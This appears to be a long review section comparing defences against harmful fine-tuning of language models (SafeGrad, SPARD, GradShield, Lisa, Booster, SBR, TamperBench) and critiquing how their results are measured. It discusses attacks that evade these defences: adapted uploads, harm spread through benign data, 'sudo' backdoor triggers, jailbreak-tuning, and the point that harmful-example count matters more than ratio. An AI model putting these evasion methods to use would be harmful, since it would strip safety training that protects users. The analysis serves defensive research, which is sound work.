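Both TOSS and DR-SFT can recognise only the kinds of harm that their degraded copy has learned. An, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between the references may be too weak for unfamiliar harm. When Li, Liu and colleagues left privacy violations out of the degraded copy's training and then added them to the upload, TOSS still reduced the ASR on HEx-PHI from 87.6% to 53.0%. However, the HEx-PHI requests cover 11 categories, so the result is weak evidence about privacy in particular. Insecure code could be even harder to recognise, since training a model on harmful conversations would not obviously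 make it assign insecure code a higher probability than secure code.

Token scores may also miss damage that is spread thinly over ordinary text. Li, Liu and colleagues tested an upload that had no openly harmful content but included harmless examples known to weaken refusals. TOSS's win rate on HEx-PHI was 55.8%, almost the same as SEAL's 55.6%. If a model becomes less safe because it has trained on many numbered lists, there may be no particular token to remove.

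Tokens are also hard to score separately from their context. Wu, Qi and colleagues found that their activation-based scores stayed high on harmless words that followed a harmful one. Scoring only the increase at each word lowered the ASR on HarmBench from 14.1% to 9.4%. Harmful words can also be missed. Once a harmful answer is under way, its next words may be predictable even to an aligned model, so they score low and stay in the loss. The model being fine-tuned then learns to continue the answer, even if the provider has masked its opening.

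## What each defence assumes about the attacker and the provider

Like TOSS and DR-SFT, the other defences make assumptions about the uploaded data, the attacker or the provider's resources, and a provider shouldn't expect the published results if those assumptions don't hold. The designers didn't tailor the attack data to the defence in their main tests, so none of the attackers in the table knows which defence the provider uses.

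| Defence | Who runs the training | Trusted data or models | Must harm show in single examples? | Attacker knows the defence? | Covers accidental damage from benign data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeInstr, Lisa | Provider, adding safe examples | Safe set | No | No | Partly |
| Safe LoRA | Provider, editing the update afterwards | Base and aligned models | No | No | Yes, on Alpaca |
| SafeGrad | Provider, correcting each step | Safe set, original model | No | No | In principle |
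| SPARD | Provider, correcting each step | Pool of safe examples similar to the attack | No | No | In principle, but untested |
| SEAL | Provider, after ranking the upload | Safe set | Yes, as high loss | No | Little |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | Provider, weighting each step | Safe set | Yes, as high loss | No | Unclear |
| Antibody | Provider, after hardening the model | Safe set, harmful answers | Yes, as an answer less likely than a refusal | No | Unclear |
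| GradShield | Provider, sometimes several times | Aligned model, reliable safety test | Yes, in the gradient | No, apart from one side test | Yes, if the safety test detects it |
| TOSS | Provider, after training two extra copies | Harmful examples, clean task examples | Yes, in single tokens | No | Little |
| DR-SFT | Provider, after training one extra copy | Harmful examples, original model | Yes, in single tokens | No | Only if single tokens cause it |

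Accidental damage matters most to honest customers, who presumably send most of the uploads, but there is little evidence on it. Chen and colleagues included harmful examples in every test of SPARD. Hu and colleagues tested their scheduler on a clean SST-2 upload and measured an ASR of 1.1%, but the ASR without a defence was only 1.3%, so there was no damage to prevent.

Hu, Huang and colleagues expect benign uploads to pass GradShield's first safety test. But judging by the damage other teams measured, a benign upload like Dolly could fail. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' models were still far less safe than before fine-tuning even when 20% of Dolly was removed. GradShield's search would probably need several rounds, and the provider might end up refusing an honest customer's job. Hu, Huang and colleagues argue that an attacker who uploads heavily contaminated data would bear the cost of the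 repeated training, but this customer would bear it too.

### When the safe examples match the attack

SPARD's safe examples come from the same four collections as the attacks. Chen and colleagues split each collection into 90% for training and 10% for testing. From the training parts, they took harmful requests with harmful answers for the attacks, and harmful requests with safe answers for the safe pool. They don't say whether the same request can appear in both. LAT-Harmful pairs each request with a harmful answer and a safe one, so the attack could teach the model to comply with a request that is refused in the safe pool.

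The overlap may extend to the test requests, because two of the collections are reworded versions of the other two. If the researchers split each collection independently, about 90% of the test requests would have a reworded version in a training part, and the pool could include a refusal of that version. The researchers also seem to have tested each attack with requests from its own collection, since the original Qwen model's attack success rate ranges from 6.5% to 36.1% across the four attacks even though none of them had affected it.

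SPARD's relevance score takes in the whole upload, including the harmful part, and favours the examples in the pool that match it most closely. A provider can see the upload, so it could compute the same scores, but it may not have a pool from the same source as the attack.

The results with poorly matched examples suggest how much this matters. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K, with SPARD's correction in the last two columns.

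| Attack | Undefended | Least similar safe examples | SPARD's usual selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.6% | 34.8% | 10.0% |
| BeaverTails as instructions | 79.5% | 56.4% | 12.6% |
| LAT-Harmful | 91.9% | 64.2% | 7.9% |
| LAT-Harmful as questions | 96.7% | 79.8% | 7.3% |

The correction clearly works when the pool contains refusals of similar requests, but it is not known whether it also protects against harm that the provider didn't foresee. The third column is not enough to tell, because the least similar examples may also have been the worst, with short or unsafe answers.

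A better test would keep the attack and the test requests fixed and change only the pool. One pool would contain refusals of the attacker's own requests, another refusals of different requests from the same collection, and a third refusals from an unrelated collection. All three would need to be equal in size and answer quality. If the ASR stayed near 10% with the unrelated pool, SPARD would be teaching the model to refuse more generally. If it rose sharply, most of the protection would depend on how closely the pool matches the attack. Existing collections allow a simple version of this test, with a BeaverTails pool and LAT-Harmful for both the attack and the test requests.

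SafeGrad's tests also have this weakness, but probably to a lesser degree. Yi and colleagues took the attack examples, safe examples and test requests from versions of BeaverTails. However, SafeGrad doesn't search for matching examples, and it worked with only ten safe examples, which can't have covered many of the attacker's requests. It must therefore generalise to some extent, at least within BeaverTails.

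Hu and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment when they attacked the scheduler with harmful data from outside BeaverTails, the source of its safe set. The low attack success rates suggest that training on unfamiliar harmful data doesn't weaken the model's refusals of familiar requests. To show whether the model learned the unfamiliar harm, the experiment would also need test requests from the same source as the attack data.

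GradShield depends less on such a match, because it needs only one harmful request and no refusals. It also uses different sources for the attack data and the test requests. GradShield reports that the choice of request hardly affects the scores, but the ten requests used to check this all came from AdvBench. A request about a very different kind of harm might rank the examples differently.

### The safety test as a gold standard

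Hu, Huang and colleagues treat the safety evaluation as a "gold standard", meaning that its score accurately reflects how safe the model is. They therefore exclude hidden triggers and encoded text. Researchers have shown that training data of this kind exists.

GradShield relies on this premise throughout, because the safety test determines whether the provider scores the upload, lowers the cut-off or releases the model. A provider could score every upload, even those that pass the first test, using about as much compute as one extra epoch. But the score measures how an example changes the first word of the model's answer to an ordinary harmful request, so it probably misses some of the same things the test misses.

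The experiments fell well short of a gold-standard evaluation. They used only 100 requests from AdvBench, so even a model that answered all of them safely could have a true failure rate of about 3% on similar requests. The keyword measure also counts an answer as a refusal if it contains phrases such as "do not" or "will not", so harmful instructions with a warning containing one of them would count as a refusal. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers, and its ratings agree with the low ASRs, so this flaw probably didn't affect the main results much. A provider would still need a far broader test, and even that could find only the behaviour that its prompts bring out.

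SafeGrad, SPARD and the scheduler don't use a safety test during training, so gaps in the evaluation affect what researchers know about these defences but not how they work. Gaps in the safe set have a more direct effect, because SafeGrad and SPARD correct the model only when its behaviour on the safe examples changes. A kind of harm that is missing from those examples may go uncorrected.

GradShield's scores and SafeGrad's KL loss also need a safe reference model. Hu, Huang and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on benign data still worked as GradShield's reference. But a provider that lets customers fine-tune an already customised model can't be sure the earlier data was benign, so it should keep using its own original model as the reference.

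### Why the results don't apply to released weights

All of these defences need the provider to run the training, or at least to edit the result before anyone uses it. If the weights are public, the only remaining protection is what the developer built into them before release. Antibody is the only defence in the table with a stage for building in that protection.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested how long this kind of protection lasts. They applied six defences, including Booster, to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples for three epochs (3,375 steps) at three learning rates. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

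In all 72 runs with a defence, the average score was 0.022 to 0.520 higher at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after three epochs, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

Other results were less uniform. A defence called VAA gives more weight to the safety examples that a model handles worst. With VAA, the score on Zephyr-7B never rose above 0.069, but the defended model was already less capable before the attack, averaging 42.5% on four general benchmarks compared with 66.4% for the original. In some other runs, the attack itself damaged the model. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, the average fell from 45.5% to 25.5% at the highest learning rate, so the attacker would have had a harmful model of little use.

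Zloczower and colleagues argue that each defence is designed for a limited attack and that nothing enforces the protection after release. Booster, for example, simulates a single harmful step, while the attacker can take thousands. They used one random seed per run. They also point out that their own three-epoch attack is limited, so a defence that survived it might still fail with more training.

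They didn't test any of the defences in the table. They discuss Antibody but leave out its example weights, because only a provider can apply them. Nguyen and colleagues measured low ASRs with those weights in place, so their results don't show how well a released model would resist harmful fine-tuning.

Longer training is less of a threat to defences that act at every step, because the provider's software keeps correcting the model throughout training. Hu and colleagues have some evidence for this from larger uploads. With 10% harmful data, increasing the upload from 1,000 to 10,000 examples raised Booster's ASR from 8.3% to 73.4%, while the scheduler's stayed at about 1%. The larger upload contained more harmful examples and took more training steps, so the test doesn't show which defeated Booster. Zloczower and colleagues varied only the length of training, and their results suggest that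 more steps alone can be enough.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can choose data to evade it. Hu, Huang and colleagues tested GradShield in this way and raised the attack success rate to 7%, but they made a single change by hand and didn't search for the most damaging data that would pass the filter.

The papers introducing SPARD and the Bayesian Data Scheduler report no comparable test. Chen and colleagues varied the source and wording of the harmful requests but did not adapt them to SPARD. Hu and colleagues don't consider an attacker who knows about the scheduler. They attribute its success to harmful data having a high loss under a safety-trained model, whatever the attack. An adaptive test would check whether that holds when an attacker tries to make it fail.

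The hidden harmful text in An, Yang and colleagues' tests is a problem for filters that judge whole examples, but it doesn't target DR-SFT's token weights.

Defences will probably do worse in adaptive tests. Zloczower and colleagues point to a long history in machine learning of defences that withstood a fixed attack but failed when the attacker changed it. They also cite earlier work by Qi, Wei and others, which found that changing the random seed, the training software or the fine-tuning data could overturn the original conclusions about RepNoise and TAR, two defences for released models. Such changes require no knowledge of a defence's weak points.

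A provider can keep its safe set and settings secret, but it should assume that an attacker knows the algorithm, because Chen and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Yi and colleagues all link to their code. A realistic test would give an independent team the algorithm but not the safe set, and allow it a fixed number of uploads. The team would report the highest ASR it achieved alongside the ASR for ordinary harmful data.

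## How robustness is measured as the harmful share rises

Even an attacker who knows nothing about a defence can choose what share of the uploaded data is harmful. Researchers therefore often plot the attack success rate (ASR) against the harmful ratio, and they describe a defence as robust if the curve stays low and flat. Such a curve is reasonable evidence about one defence in one test, but much weaker evidence about how defences in different papers compare, because the same ratio can mean different amounts of harmful training and judges disagree about which answers are unsafe. At a ratio of about 10%, undefended fine-tuning produced an ASR of 34% in one of the papers below and 95% in another.

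### How researchers make a curve

Researchers repeat the standard test at each harmful ratio, with a fresh copy of the model each time, and plot the resulting attack success rates. Each defence needs its own run at every ratio, so testing six defences at five ratios takes 30 runs. This is probably why most curves show only one run per point.

Small differences between points may be noise. With 1,000 test requests, an ASR of 4% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the range of 3.3% to 4.4% in SafeGrad's main test is consistent with no change. GradShield's tests used 100 requests, so a measured ASR of 1% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Results also vary between training runs. Hu, Huang and colleagues ran their identity-shifting test five times, and the standard deviation of the ASR was 4 points for SafeInstr, 12 for undefended training and 29 for Safe LoRA.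 Safe LoRA's average ASR was 62%, so a single run could have made it look either fairly good or useless.

The undefended model's ASR can also reach a ceiling. In SafeGrad's test, it rose only from 51.0% to 53.8% as the harmful ratio rose from 10% to 25%, while SafeInstr's ASR more than doubled. In GradShield's ratio test, the undefended model was at 95% or above throughout, so there is no way to tell how much stronger the attack became.

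Harmful examples can also distort task accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' tests on SST-2, undefended training reached 81.5% accuracy with clean data but 91.7% when 5% of the data was harmful. They suggest that the earlier safety training had made the model less able to learn, and that the harmful examples undid some of it. Their scheduler reached about 94% in both cases, so its lead over undefended training was about 12 points with clean data and about 2 points with 5% harmful data.

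### The settings in four papers

The table shows the main tests by ratio for SafeGrad, the Bayesian Data Scheduler and GradShield, and the main GSM8K test for SPARD. The last row is for a ratio of 10%.

| | SafeGrad | Scheduler | SPARD | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Customer's task | SST-2 | SST-2 | GSM8K | Dialogue summaries |
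| Ratios tested | 5–25% | 0–100% | 10% only | 10–90% |
| Harmful examples | Replace benign ones | Replace benign ones | Added | Replace benign ones (added in other tests) |
| Number of harmful examples | 50–250 | 0–1,000 | 10% of the task data | 100–900 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Epochs | 10 | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Judge | Llama-Guard-3-8B | BeaverTails classifier | GPT-4o-mini, ratings above 2 | No refusal phrase |
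| Undefended ASR | 51.0% | 33.7% | 87.9% | 95% |

The starting models also differ in who made them safe. Hu and colleagues did the safety training themselves, using a public safe set, while the other three teams started from versions that the models' developers had already made safe.

Adding and replacing also give different scales. If researchers add harmful examples equal to a fraction $a$ of the benign ones, the harmful share of the whole upload is

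$$p = \frac{a}{1+a}$$

SPARD's 10% is relative to the number of benign examples, so harmful examples make up 9.1% of the upload. The difference between the two percentages is small here but grows quickly as harmful examples are added. When there are as many harmful examples as benign ones, SPARD's measure gives 100%, while the harmful share of the upload is 50%.

### A ratio is not a dose

Hu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the ratio alone doesn't determine the damage. In one experiment, they kept the ratio at 10% and increased the upload from 500 to 2,000 examples, and the ASR of Booster, the defence that hardens a model in advance, rose from 3.8% to 33.6%. In another, they kept the upload at 1,000 examples and raised the ratio. The table matches the two experiments by number of harmful examples.

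| Harmful examples | Booster's ASR, ratio fixed at 10% | Booster's ASR, upload fixed at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.8% (500 in total) | 4.8% (ratio 5%) |
| 100 | 8.3% (1,000 in total) | 8.3% (ratio 10%) |
| 150 | 20.1% (1,500 in total) | 14.2% (ratio 15%) |
| 200 | 33.6% (2,000 in total) | 25.5% (ratio 20%) |

The number of harmful examples predicts Booster's ASR far better than their share of the data does. Of two uploads with 200 harmful examples each, the one with the lower harmful share led to a higher ASR. Training on it also took twice as many steps (4,000 instead of 2,000), which may explain the difference.

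A provider that limits the harmful ratio, for example by rejecting uploads in which a classifier flags more than 10% of the examples, would therefore let customers with large uploads do much more harm. A limit on the number of flagged examples would be safer.

Multiplying the number of harmful examples by the number of epochs measures a model's exposure more closely than the harmful share does. At a ratio of 10%, SafeGrad's test exposed the model to harmful examples 1,000 times, the scheduler's 2,000 times and GradShield's 300 times. Chen and colleagues don't give the size of their GSM8K upload, but the dataset has about 7,500 training problems, and they added more from another source. If they used the whole dataset, the model saw harmful examples at least 7,500 times, three times as often as in SafeGrad's test at 25%.

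Exposure still doesn't explain why GradShield's attack, with the fewest exposures, had the highest undefended ASR. Its training steps were much larger. Its learning rate was ten times that of SafeGrad or the scheduler, and LoRA also scales the update. The software usually multiplies $BA$ by a constant, alpha divided by the rank, before adding it to the frozen weights. This multiplier was 4 for GradShield, 2 for SafeGrad and 0.125 for both the scheduler and SPARD. The product of the multiplier and the learning rate was therefore 320 times as large for GradShield as for the scheduler. A higher rank offsets part of this difference because it gives the update more components, but a reader who compares only learning rates will misjudge the strength of these attacks.

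### One defence, two papers

Yi et al. and Chen et al. both tested SafeGrad and Lisa on Qwen2.5-7B with SST-2. Yi et al. report averages over harmful ratios from 5% to 25%, while Chen et al. report results for the BeaverTails attack at 10%.

| ASR | Yi and colleagues' test | Chen and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 25.8% |
| Undefended | 45.5% | 44.4% |
| Lisa | 21.8% | 26.8% |
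| SafeGrad | 5.8% | 33.4% |

The difference in judges probably accounts for much of SafeGrad's apparent decline. SafeGrad's KL loss pulls the model towards its original predictions, so it can hardly push the ASR far below that of the original model, which was already 25.8% by Chen and colleagues' judge. The SafeGrad paper doesn't report the original model's ASR, but if it was around 5% by Llama Guard, the difference in judges would account for about 20 of the 28 points between the two results.

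A stricter judge should also have raised the undefended model's ASR, but that was slightly lower in Chen and colleagues' test, so their attack on this task was probably milder. A stricter judge also doesn't explain why Lisa beat SafeGrad in one paper and did much worse than it in the other.

SafeGrad did worst on Llama-3.2-3B with GSM8K, where its ASR averaged 71.8% over four attacks. The average conceals a large difference between the two sources of harmful data:

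| Attack | Original model | Undefended | Lisa | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 41.8% | 87.2% | 32.2% | 50.8% |
| BeaverTails as instructions | 52.2% | 79.5% | 45.7% | 59.1% |
| LAT-Harmful | 16.4% | 99.0% | 9.9% | 78.8% |
| LAT-Harmful as questions | 12.0% | 99.8% | 9.0% | 98.4% |

SafeGrad prevented most of the damage from BeaverTails data, keeping the model within 9 points of the original, but little or none of the damage from LAT-Harmful data. Qwen showed a similar but much weaker pattern, with SafeGrad ending about 6 points above the original model on the two BeaverTails attacks and 12 to 20 points above it on the others. SafeGrad's own tests couldn't have revealed this weakness because they all used BeaverTails for the harmful data. But Chen and colleagues don't say which safe examples they gave SafeGrad or whether they adjusted its settings for Llama, and either could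 have contributed to it.

### The strength of the harmful data

Older defences look even worse in Hu, Huang and colleagues' results. With LAT-Harmful data, SafeInstr, SEAL and Safe LoRA gave little or no protection. Yet Hsu and colleagues had reported an ASR of 8.8% for Safe LoRA in what looks like almost the same test. Both teams used 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

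| ASR (keywords) | Hsu and colleagues | LAT-Harmful | Red-teaming | Identity-shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 45.5% | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| SafeInstr | 10.3% | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 99% | 18% | 62% |
| SEAL | – | 98% | 15% | – |

The last three columns are from the GradShield paper. The undefended row shows that Hsu and colleagues' attack was much weaker than the one with LAT-Harmful. They also used an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat.

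SafeInstr's results depend mostly on the fine-tuning data. Its 100 safe examples prevented nearly all the damage from the red-teaming and identity-shifting data but almost none from LAT-Harmful, possibly because LAT-Harmful pairs harmful requests with compliant answers, which directly contradict the safe examples. The identity-shifting data doesn't contradict them in this way, since it never shows the model answering a harmful request. Judging SafeInstr only by its result on LAT-Harmful, or only by its results on the other two datasets, would therefore be misleading.

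Safe LoRA failed on all three kinds of data, which suggests that its settings also contributed. Hu, Huang and colleagues ran the official code with its default projection parameters on Llama-3.1-8B. Hsu and colleagues had needed to project about three times as many updates on Llama-3 as on Llama-2, so the defaults may have left most of the harmful updates unchanged.

### How the rivals are tuned

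The effect of tuning is clearest in Lisa. Its designers set the proximal weight $\rho$ to 1 by default, but Hu and colleagues tried four values from 0.001 to 1 and chose 0.01, which lets the model move about 100 times as far in each customer phase for the same gradient. Papers call both versions just "Lisa".

Four teams have tested Lisa on GSM8K:

| Model | Undefended ASR | Lisa's ASR | Undefended accuracy | Lisa's accuracy |
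|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.2% | 8.2% | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8% | 5.1% | 15.2% | 12.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.9% | 19.1% | 86.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 40.4% | 82.8% | 72.2% |

The rows come, in order, from Yi and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *Safety Anchor*. In Chen and colleagues' test, Lisa barely changed the Qwen model's safety or its performance in mathematics. A smaller $\rho$ would probably have let the model learn more but protected it less. Chen and colleagues don't report Lisa's settings, so their comparison shows that SPARD beats one version of Lisa, and a better-tuned version might narrow the gap.

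Designers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and even careful researchers may do so without noticing. A fair procedure would give every method the same number of trial runs and choose settings by the same rule, such as taking the lowest ASR among settings that keep task accuracy within two points of undefended training.

### What judges count as unsafe

The judges in these papers apply different standards. Llama Guard and the BeaverTails classifier check for unsafe content, while a keyword test counts even an evasive or nonsensical answer as a successful attack. Rating-based judges depend on a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set low.

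Their own figures are enough to estimate the effect of the threshold. The original Qwen model's answers to BeaverTails requests had an average rating of 1.71 out of 5, and 25.8% of them rated above 2. No more than about 10% of the answers can therefore have been rated 5, the only rating that Qi and colleagues counted as unsafe. Counting only 5s as unsafe, rather than every rating above 2, would cut the ASR for the same answers by more than half.

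The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. With red-teaming data, GradShield had a lower keyword ASR than filtering with Llama Guard (6% compared with 11%), but GPT-4.1 gave the GradShield model's answers a slightly worse average rating (1.20 compared with 1.12). The differences are small, and neither method left a dangerous model, but reporting only one of the two measures would make one method look clearly better. The two measures agree much better in extreme cases, such as undefended training on LAT-Harmful, which produced a model with a keyword ASR of 98% and an average rating of 4.96.

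### The ratio tables in *Safety Anchor*

*Safety Anchor* tests several defences on three models at harmful-data ratios from 5% to 30%, and existing methods perform unusually poorly in its tests. The paper argues that defences fail under long training because a large model has so many redundant weights that training can reach harmful behaviour by routes the defence doesn't block. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on harmful data while penalising its distance from the original weights. The ASR rose from 8% after 60 steps to 73% after 600, although the distance barely changed. In another, they restricted each update to a single random direction per layer on the input side, and the ASR still exceeded 65% for all eight random choices.

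Their own method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), constrains the point just before the model chooses a token. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the final layer's activation at the end of a harmful request $x$, and $h_0(x)$ the original model's activation there. SBR minimises

$$L_{\text{customer}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert h_\theta(x_k) - h_0(x_k) \rVert^2$$

over $K$ harmful requests, which the paper calls anchors. The main tests use eight anchors and $\lambda = 50$, but one anchor was enough to cut the ASR from 67.8% to about 6%. The choice of layer mattered much more. Applying the same penalty at layer 30 of 32 gave an ASR of 55.9%, compared with 5.8% at the last layer.

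The table shows how the attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 changed as the harmful share of the 1,000 examples rose from 5% to 30%. DeepAlign keeps the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens close to the original model's.

| ASR at 5% → 30% | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.9% → 74.3% | 66.5% → 70.5% | 58.1% → 70.6% |
| Booster | 59.4% → 67.3% | 51.4% → 65.4% | 53.3% → 60.9% |
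| Lisa | 52.0% → 60.6% | 26.3% → 45.0% | 51.6% → 58.7% |
| DeepAlign | 21.5% → 33.3% | 15.8% → 33.6% | 26.7% → 24.1% |
| SBR | 4.1% → 7.3% | 5.4% → 6.2% | 4.2% → 10.3% |

SBR's lead is far too large to be noise, though its ASR on Gemma slightly exceeds the 10% limit the paper claims for all models and ratios. The tables also probably contain a copying error. For Vaccine, another defence that hardens the model in advance, the Qwen figures at 10%, 20% and 30% are identical to those for Llama, and the average doesn't match the row. Booster's figures at 10% are also identical for the two models.

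The results for Booster conflict sharply with those in the scheduler's paper, even though the tests look alike. Both used SST-2, 1,000 examples, the BeaverTails classifier, 20 epochs and the same learning rate. At a ratio of 10%, the ASRs were:

| Paper's own method | Model | Undefended | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Llama-2-7B | 33.7% | 23.7% | 8.3% |
| Scheduler | Qwen2-7B | 25.5% | 9.5% | 1.6% |
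| Scheduler | Gemma-2-9B | 64.3% | 30.8% | 11.2% |
| SBR | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| SBR | Gemma-1.1-7B | 71.2% | 59.4% | 61.3% |

The judge can't explain this, because it is the same. Attack strength, as measured by ASR after undefended training, can't explain it either. The undefended ASR for Gemma-2-9B was close to those in *Safety Anchor*, and Booster still reduced it to 11.2%. The remaining possible explanations are the models and the training settings. *Safety Anchor* used a LoRA multiplier of 1, eight times the value in the scheduler's paper, and larger updates are a known weakness of defences that harden the model in advance. *Safety Anchor* also took Booster's settings from the official code and doesn't mention adjusting them for the new models.

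Two other tests in *Safety Anchor* varied something besides the harmful ratio and found differences that a curve over ratios would not have shown. In a test over 50 epochs, some defences had failed by the fifth, while SBR held throughout. In a test with hidden triggers, half of the harmful requests ended in the word "sudo" and had harmful answers, while the other half had refusals. Lisa's ASR was 2.1% on requests without the trigger and 31.4% on requests with it, compared with 1.8% and 4.7% for SBR.

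### What *TamperBench* standardises

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) offer a common test for models with public weights. They argue that researchers can't compare existing defences because each paper uses its own attacks, measures and settings. They also cite a review which found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful training, but independent testers have confirmed several hundred at most.

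The software runs nine attacks, including ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, fine-tuning on harmful data with and without LoRA, and direct changes to a model's activations. For each combination of model and attack, it searches over 40 training configurations and keeps the most damaging. This removes a major source of disagreement, since nobody has to choose a single learning rate or number of epochs and assume it is representative.

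The search has to exclude attacks that break the model. *TamperBench* therefore allows a configuration only if the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10% relative to the original model. Without this limit, the judge rates some models as very harmful even though they have lost much of the ability that would make their answers useful to an attacker.

The main measure of harm is StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. All 21 models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences, had worst-case scores above 0.74. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful examples written in the style of jailbreak prompts. Hossain and colleagues also compared StrongREJECT with three other safety tests. The increases in scores after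 an attack correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71, so even standard tests give only moderately consistent measures of the damage.

*TamperBench* includes software for seven defences that act before release, Booster among them, and leaves out those that need a provider to run the training. It doesn't cover SafeGrad, SPARD, the scheduler or GradShield, so it can't settle the disagreements about them. It also doesn't plot robustness against the harmful ratio. Its jailbreak-tuning attacks use only harmful data, since someone who holds the weights has no reason to hide it among benign examples.

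Its search would still be useful for a fine-tuning service if it varied what a customer can choose: the size of the upload, the number of harmful examples, their wording and the benign task that surrounds them. Customers can't usually set the learning rate, so a provider could keep its own training settings fixed during the search.

### What a fair comparison should report

The raw ASR matters to a provider, but it mixes the effect of the defence with the safety of the original model. Two simple ratios separate them:

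$$\text{damage prevented} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{undefended}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{defended}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{undefended}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{original}}}$$

$$\text{learning kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{defended}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{undefended}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}}$$

For Chen and colleagues' main test with Qwen and GSM8K, they give:

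| | Damage prevented | Learning kept |
|---|---|---|
| SafeInstr | 21% | 95% |
| Lisa | 100% | 8% |
| SafeGrad | 84% | 88% |
| SPARD | 114% | 89% |

SPARD exceeds 100% because it left the model safer than it was originally. SafeGrad looks much better here than its ASR of 30.2% suggests. These ratios become unstable when fine-tuning causes little damage or teaches little, so they should accompany the raw figures. At a minimum, a comparison should also include:

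- the ASR and task accuracy of the original model, and of undefended training at every ratio, including 0%;
- the numbers of harmful and benign examples, with at least one test that changes the size of the upload at a fixed ratio;
- the learning rate, batch size, epochs, and LoRA rank and alpha;
- results for at least two sources of harmful data, one of them strong enough to break the undefended model;
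- the same answers scored by two judges, with the exact threshold for each;
- the settings of every rival method and how the researchers chose them;
- at least three runs per point, with the spread between them.

Testing undefended training, SafeInstr, Lisa, SafeGrad and SPARD at five harmful-data ratios, with three runs each, is feasible for a research group. At the speeds Chen and colleagues measured for Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K, it would take about 15 days on one A800 GPU, or two days on eight.
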